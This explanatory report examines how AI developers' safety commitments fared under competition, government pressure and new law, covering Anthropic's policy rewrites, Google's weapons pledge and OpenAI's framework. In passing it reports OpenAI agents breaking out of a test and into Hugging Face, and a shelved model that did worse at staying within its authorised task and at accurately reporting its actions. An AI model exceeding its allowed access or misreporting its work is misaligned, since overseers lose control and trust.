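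Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Some commitments remain unconditional. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has, if it could adopt it at similar cost, but it does not commit to delaying a model in the meantime. The rewrite did not lower any safeguard already in place.

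The main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The report covers the company's models as a group, including some used only internally, and must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

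### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It revised the promise before the situation arose, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it.

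The company also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Stronger models also become available before such studies end. Such evidence was unlikely to persuade a US government that had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

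Anthropic adds that higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. For example, it cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". But the standard that version 3.0 turned into a recommendation is Level 4, so RAND's judgement does not show that Anthropic would have been unable to meet it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that strict thresholds created the wrong incentives, because a company that might have to stop work if its model crosses a threshold has a reason to decide that the model has not crossed it.

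Anthropic's record makes this plausible. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0. A critic could see the same events as Anthropic removing a threshold just as its models were about to reach it. However, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what an affirmative case would have contained.

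### The critics and GovAI

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He also asks how far the company benefited from people who acted on its promises. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of its commitment to pause cannot easily undo that decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, commented that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

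Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. Williams and Freund agree that many people understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Their view of the rewrite is mixed. They disliked it at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and they doubt that a Risk Report showing high risk would cause the same reaction. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

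They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to play down the risk it was adding. They think admitting a constraint is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. They also value the Risk Reports because no other frontier developer explained its decisions in as structured a way.

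Part of this defence supports the critics, since Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. If they were right, the rewrite reduced safety less than it seemed to, but only because the original promise had been worth less than it seemed.

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The 2026 safety index recorded that three rivals had weakened theirs by June, although the timing alone does not show that they were following Anthropic. Williams and Freund also complained that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since campaigned more, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a law that would make all frontier developers publish risk reports and engage independent evaluators.

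### Moving thresholds

Anthropic made four further revisions by July 2026, some of which added oversight. For example, Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model now has to replace scarce, world-leading expertise, whereas significant help to a skilled team used to be enough. But the weapon now only has to threaten damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas the earlier text required damage "far beyond" it.

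The AI research threshold changed most. Version 3.1 specified that AI had to double the rate at which AI capabilities improve, rather than researchers' productivity. If developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI did a large share of the research but progress slowed for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company could depend heavily on AI researchers without crossing it.

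Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. For it to be met otherwise, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace, find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, and think the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

### The Risk Reports under review

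The Risk Reports replaced the pause as the policy's main check. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

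The second report came out in August. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. The gap must have opened by September 2025, when the pause commitment was still in force. The earlier policy's strict text did not prevent this lapse in the safeguards it required, but the new policy obliges Anthropic to report noteworthy lapses of this kind.

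Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

In November METR published two more studies, this time after seeing extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the AI research threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

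METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was true of the central estimate but gave readers little idea how close the company was to its own threshold.

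Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The estimate's range, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, is too wide to establish whether the pace had doubled. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

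Anthropic's policy did not require these reviews, because the company had not yet declared the threshold met. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report either. Anthropic had done more than its policy required, which led to a published correction of its own account.

### Crossing the threshold in November 2026

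Anthropic announced in its prospectus, the filing for investors that a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

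Allowing expectations to count makes sense, because by the time tests show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But it also makes the decision hard to check. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR's list of redacted evidence includes forecasts for future models.

Once the threshold is met, version 3.4 commits Anthropic to:

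- complete ambitious research projects on security;
- keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- test systematically whether its Claude models behave as intended;
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- report on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert.

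Some of this work was well advanced. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its classifiers on 6 October, almost three months ahead of target. Anthropic itself judged the system a success, by comparing its findings with those of paid outsiders.

The policy did not require a pause. It is unclear whether even its two promises to delay could apply, since they depend on a highly capable model and Anthropic did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, which it had just released, met the threshold. Under version 2.2, if a model had reached a threshold of this kind, Anthropic would have had to have the matching safeguards ready, pause, or use its escape clause. Nobody can know which it would have chosen, partly because it never fully defined those safeguards.

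The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more honest about a threshold when crossing it does not force a halt. It fits the critics' view equally well, because declaring a threshold is easy when the consequences are mostly steps the company already planned to take.

### A two-week wait and a six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced restraints that the policy had not required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers should slow down. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.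 Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once rapid self-improvement began, so the waits would total only 12 weeks. Researchers could also keep using the previous model during each wait, which would make the real delay even shorter.

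The postponed training probably costs Anthropic more. It is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the argument for version 3.0, since Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But a six-week delay is much easier to afford than an open-ended pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the measures to be expensive.

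Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, and it includes neither the wait nor the delay. Anthropic could therefore end the experiment without revising its policy.

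## Other commitments tested by rivals, customers and governments

Before it had to choose between pausing and losing ground to competitors, Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. Other commitments have faced more immediate tests. For almost seven years Google had a pledge that ruled out some military business. OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival was careless, yet in September 2026 it cancelled a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests. In February 2026 the US government threatened to punish Anthropic unless it lifted two limits on military use of its models.

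### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's pledge grew out of a staff revolt. The company had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google published its pledge on 7 June, days after confirming that it would not renew the contract (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

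Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". The pledge had no expiry date and no clause releasing Google from it because of what competitors did, although Google said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

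The pledge did not clearly forbid the project that had provoked it. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage may help someone choose a target, but Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to recognise objects. Google also did not specify which surveillance norms it meant, and it listed military work that it would continue, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

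The pledge cost Google little revenue at first, because the company had already decided to let the Maven contract lapse. It cost Google more in future business. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But Google also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the pledge may not have been decisive.

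Nobody outside Google had a right to inspect its contracts. Journalists and campaign groups could read the published principles, but only employees could compare them with the company's projects. The pledge therefore depended heavily on the employees who had demanded it, and they could leave or lose interest.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Jersey Evening Post (2025) quotes the replacement, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with aims that include widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The new text describes how Google will manage whatever it builds instead of excluding certain products. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, relays a report in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that the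 new language was vague enough to allow military weapons and surveillance.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, gave two reasons. They wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it, Computer Weekly reports. They also said the principles needed updating because the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025).

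The argument about competition could justify selling AI to the armed forces of democratic countries, but it doesn't explain why Google dropped its promise on surveillance, which only ruled out surveillance that breaks accepted norms. Changes in technology might justify redrawing the limits, but Google removed them.

Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) points out that Google dropped the promise weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. OpenAI and Meta had already loosened their restrictions on military use during 2024. The timing is consistent with Google wanting to please the new administration, to keep up with its rivals, or both.

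### OpenAI's clause for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in advance how the company will respond to competition. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Before releasing a model that reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development.

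The escape clause applies if another developer produces a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

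The first condition gets easier to meet as the rival's model gets more dangerous. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year. If OpenAI weakened the safeguards on a similar model, attackers would gain little they did not already have, and the chance might rise to 1.1%. Without the rival's model, the same decision might raise the chance from zero to 1%. OpenAI gives no figure for what counts as a meaningful increase.

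OpenAI says the third condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". It would help if two developers both had such a clause, because neither could lower its safeguards below the other's. But a third developer with no safeguards could still lead both to reduce theirs to just above that level.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which should include the risk from other companies' models if that was decisive, but it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

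The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI could lose customers and time by keeping stricter safeguards than a rival, and the clause lets it avoid part of that loss. The clause is more demanding than a general right to match competitors, though, because OpenAI would have to admit publicly to using it.

### The model OpenAI shelved

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed its own work for reasons that had little to do with rivals. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned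 training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

The framework applies more directly to this pause than to the later cancellation. For a model at the Critical level in cyberattacks, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI stopped a large part of its work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under stricter controls. It had determined only that Astra "may" have reached the threshold, and it did not explain whether the new controls met the Critical standard. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it fully followed the framework. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August it was still promising a revision.

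OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the October release (relayed by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

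The framework probably did not require the cancellation. It treats deception that undermines safeguards as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it. If a model with such a tendency also reaches High or Critical capability in one of the three main areas, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work. GPT-6.1 Astra may well have fallen under this rule, since its predecessor had possibly reached the Critical level in cyberattacks.

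But OpenAI could have satisfied the rule in several ways. The framework lists good alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as intended, as one possible argument that a model is safe, alongside effective monitoring and restrictions on what the model can access. The framework sets no maximum rate of deception and does not require a new model to be at least as honest as the last one.

OpenAI seems instead to have applied a newer standard. In August it said it now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, as part of an approach that went beyond its existing framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the cancellation became public, the company said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". If it did apply the newer standard, OpenAI showed more restraint than its published commitment required, and it could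 return to that commitment without breaking a promise.

The decision was a real but limited loss for OpenAI. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, so OpenAI still had a current product to sell. On 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the cancelled model was due, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a successor.

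Releasing the model would have had drawbacks for OpenAI too. Customers who let an AI agent use their files and accounts need it to stay within its instructions and report honestly on what it did. Another incident soon after the Hugging Face break-in would also have been embarrassing. Commercial interest was therefore probably at least partly aligned with caution. The escape clause covers the opposite situation, in which caution loses business to a less careful rival, so the cancellation does not show how OpenAI would use the clause.

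Outsiders had little part in OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" choice but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Under a programme OpenAI has since announced (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November), METR and three other organisations examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. These assessors arrived too late to check the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed in September.

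### Anthropic's refusal to lift two military limits

Anthropic had sold its models to the US military on terms that allowed most defence and intelligence work. Its contract with the Department of Defense, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei said the company would not allow its models to be used for "mass domestic surveillance" or "fully autonomous weapons".

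Both limits were narrow. Anthropic did not object to foreign intelligence work, or to partly autonomous weapons if a person decides when to attack. Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be useful and offered to help with research on making them reliable. On surveillance, he warned that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of any person's life.

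The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no plans for either of the excluded uses but objected to a supplier deciding what the military could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. The government threatened to respond to a refusal by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel its cooperation. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated its models as essential to national security.

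Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He said no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal notice followed in early March, and Anthropic read it more narrowly, as covering only the use of its models in Pentagon contracts.

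Anthropic could have afforded to lose a $200 million contract over its two narrow limits. The government's designation threatened much more, because many of Anthropic's business customers also sell to the military. Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

The dispute took place almost entirely in public, so customers, investors and Anthropic's staff could see what the company was being asked to give up. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting its limits. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the contract contained protections against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it strengthened the wording on surveillance a few days later after criticism.

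Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in a federal court in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

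The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts in April 2026 but able to keep working with other agencies. Both were interim, and neither court had finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

### Which pressures weakened which promises

These disputes are known because they became news, so they are not a representative sample. A company has reason to publicise a model it cancelled for safety, but not a condition it gave up in a contract negotiation. If a government threat succeeds in private, outsiders may never hear of it. The cases can suggest how a particular pressure works, but they cannot be used to estimate how often commitments survive it.

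Competition seems to have worn down the promises that put companies at a growing disadvantage. Google had ruled out a whole class of business indefinitely, and it gave up more by doing so as its rivals began to take military work. It faced no deadline at which giving way would have looked like surrender. The pause that Anthropic abandoned in February 2026 was similar, since every month of waiting would have put the company further behind.

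The government put far more sudden pressure on Anthropic's military limits, but the company did not give way at the deadline. The two limits were easy for anyone to understand, and people would have noticed at once if Anthropic had dropped them. The company could also challenge the government in court, whereas no court can order a competitor to slow down. Firm leadership alone does not explain the difference, because the same leaders had dropped the pause commitment two days before they refused the Pentagon.

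The subject of a promise also does not seem to determine whether a company keeps it, since Google and Anthropic both restricted military uses of AI. Google removed its pledge after more than six years, but that pledge was much broader than Anthropic's and had been in place for longer. Anthropic's stand in the spring of 2026 shows that it would accept a large loss for a few weeks.

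## What the law requires of developers and what rests on promises

No American law prevented Google from deleting its pledge on weapons in February 2025. If Google now broke a promise in its published safety framework, California could fine it. New York will have a similar rule from January 2027, and the European Union has regulated the most capable models since August 2025. These laws require large developers to write a framework and follow it, but let each company decide most of what its framework promises.

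### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires these large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic capabilities, choose safeguards and protect unreleased models from theft. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, lists further duties to update the framework every year, report risk assessments to the state and protect whistleblowers. Whistleblowers matter because SB 53 provides no inspectors, and employees can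 see whether a company follows its framework.

A large developer violates California's SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about whether it is following it. The state's attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025) and can seek up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

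New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban. The final law uses California's definition of a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

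Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments also cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation, the same as in California, and $3 million for later ones. New York could become stricter than California in other ways too, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

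### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, has such risk. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security.

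The Act states these duties in general terms. As Williams and Freund note, the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice makes them more concrete. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta declined when the code came out in July 2025.

Under the code, developers of models with systemic risk write a framework, follow it and send it to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only if that is needed to assess or reduce risk. Mistral, which had published no framework by June 2026, may therefore have given regulators one that outsiders cannot read.

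| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | Framework and a report on each new frontier model | Framework and a report on each new frontier model | Summaries, where necessary |
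| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they signed the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum penalty is $300 million in the EU and $1 million for a single violation in California. All three laws also use the computing power used in training to decide which models to cover, so they could miss a model that becomes dangerous through more efficient training. The EU can designate such a model individually.

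### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

None of these laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. SB 53 defines the harm it covers as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But a company could in principle tolerate a 5% chance of such an incident and still obey SB 53, if its framework described how it reached that decision and it followed the framework.

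The two state laws don't require a pause either, but a company whose framework commits it to one has to pause or change the framework.

The EU comes closer. Signatories of the code promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria each company sets for itself. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, so it could stop a release there even if the company considered the risk acceptable.

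In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its public commitment to pause. It had already signed the code, so it still had a related promise to European regulators, although Anthropic itself first judges whether the risk is acceptable.

### Proposals and promises in Washington

Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

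The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements in the meantime. An executive order in June 2026 invited companies to give security agencies early access to their models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release. In late September the White House announced an accord with the industry. The vice-president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

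On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for parts of the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as calling the accord "nonbinding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise to hire auditors goes further than California's SB 53, which requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but not to hire any.

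A company may still find it hard to refuse the White House. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that officials already have an informal say over releases. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may comply with requests that have no basis in statute. But that pressure could disappear with a change of policy or president, and a company has no published rule to appeal to if officials treat it worse than its rivals.

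The advocacy group ARI and other organisations asked the Senate in September for binding standards, arguing that the companies' commitments to transparency were "ultimately only voluntary" (ARI, 2026). Companies do choose whether to make a commitment, but once they describe their safety practices to the public, older laws may apply to what they have said.

### When a safety claim becomes a legal liability

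The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This applies even if the company made the claim voluntarily, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC has long enforced privacy promises in this way. Facebook told users that they could control who saw their information, and the agency accused it of deception for sharing that information more widely. Facebook settled the case, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

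The FTC has demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI over recent safety incidents. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands in October and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

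The subpoenas request evidence and do not establish that either company deceived anyone. With the documents requested, investigators could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with its incident records, which is how promises could come into a case. The FTC could also call a practice unfair without relying on any promise, if the practice caused substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh.

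California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, relies more openly on the company's assurances. It concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave misleading public assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

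The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. OpenAI's statements are central to the claim that it misled people. A nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, so the state could pursue it even if OpenAI had promised nothing. Courts have not yet tested either claim.

The case also shows that a promise can be hard to check even with legal powers. California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. The state presents those responses as obstruction.

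Deception law gives much better protection against false descriptions of safeguards than against the revision of commitments. A company that says "We test our models in secure environments" is describing its current practice, and that description may be false. "We will pause if our safeguards are not ready" is a statement of intention, and a company that sincerely meant it can usually change its mind without having deceived anyone.

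### Why penalties might produce vaguer promises

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise, it has a reason to promise less. A prosecutor can check an exact date if a company's framework requires tests every three months, but not if it requires them "at appropriate intervals." The penalty falls on the company that made the clearer promise, even if it tests its models more often than a rival that made a vaguer one.

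The risk of violating SB 53 can discourage honest companies as well as careless ones from committing to specific deadlines. Anthropic once completed a round of tests three days late and itself disclosed the lapse. If it put the same deadline in a framework covered by SB 53, a similar delay could become a violation, so even a company that intended to meet the deadline might leave it out.

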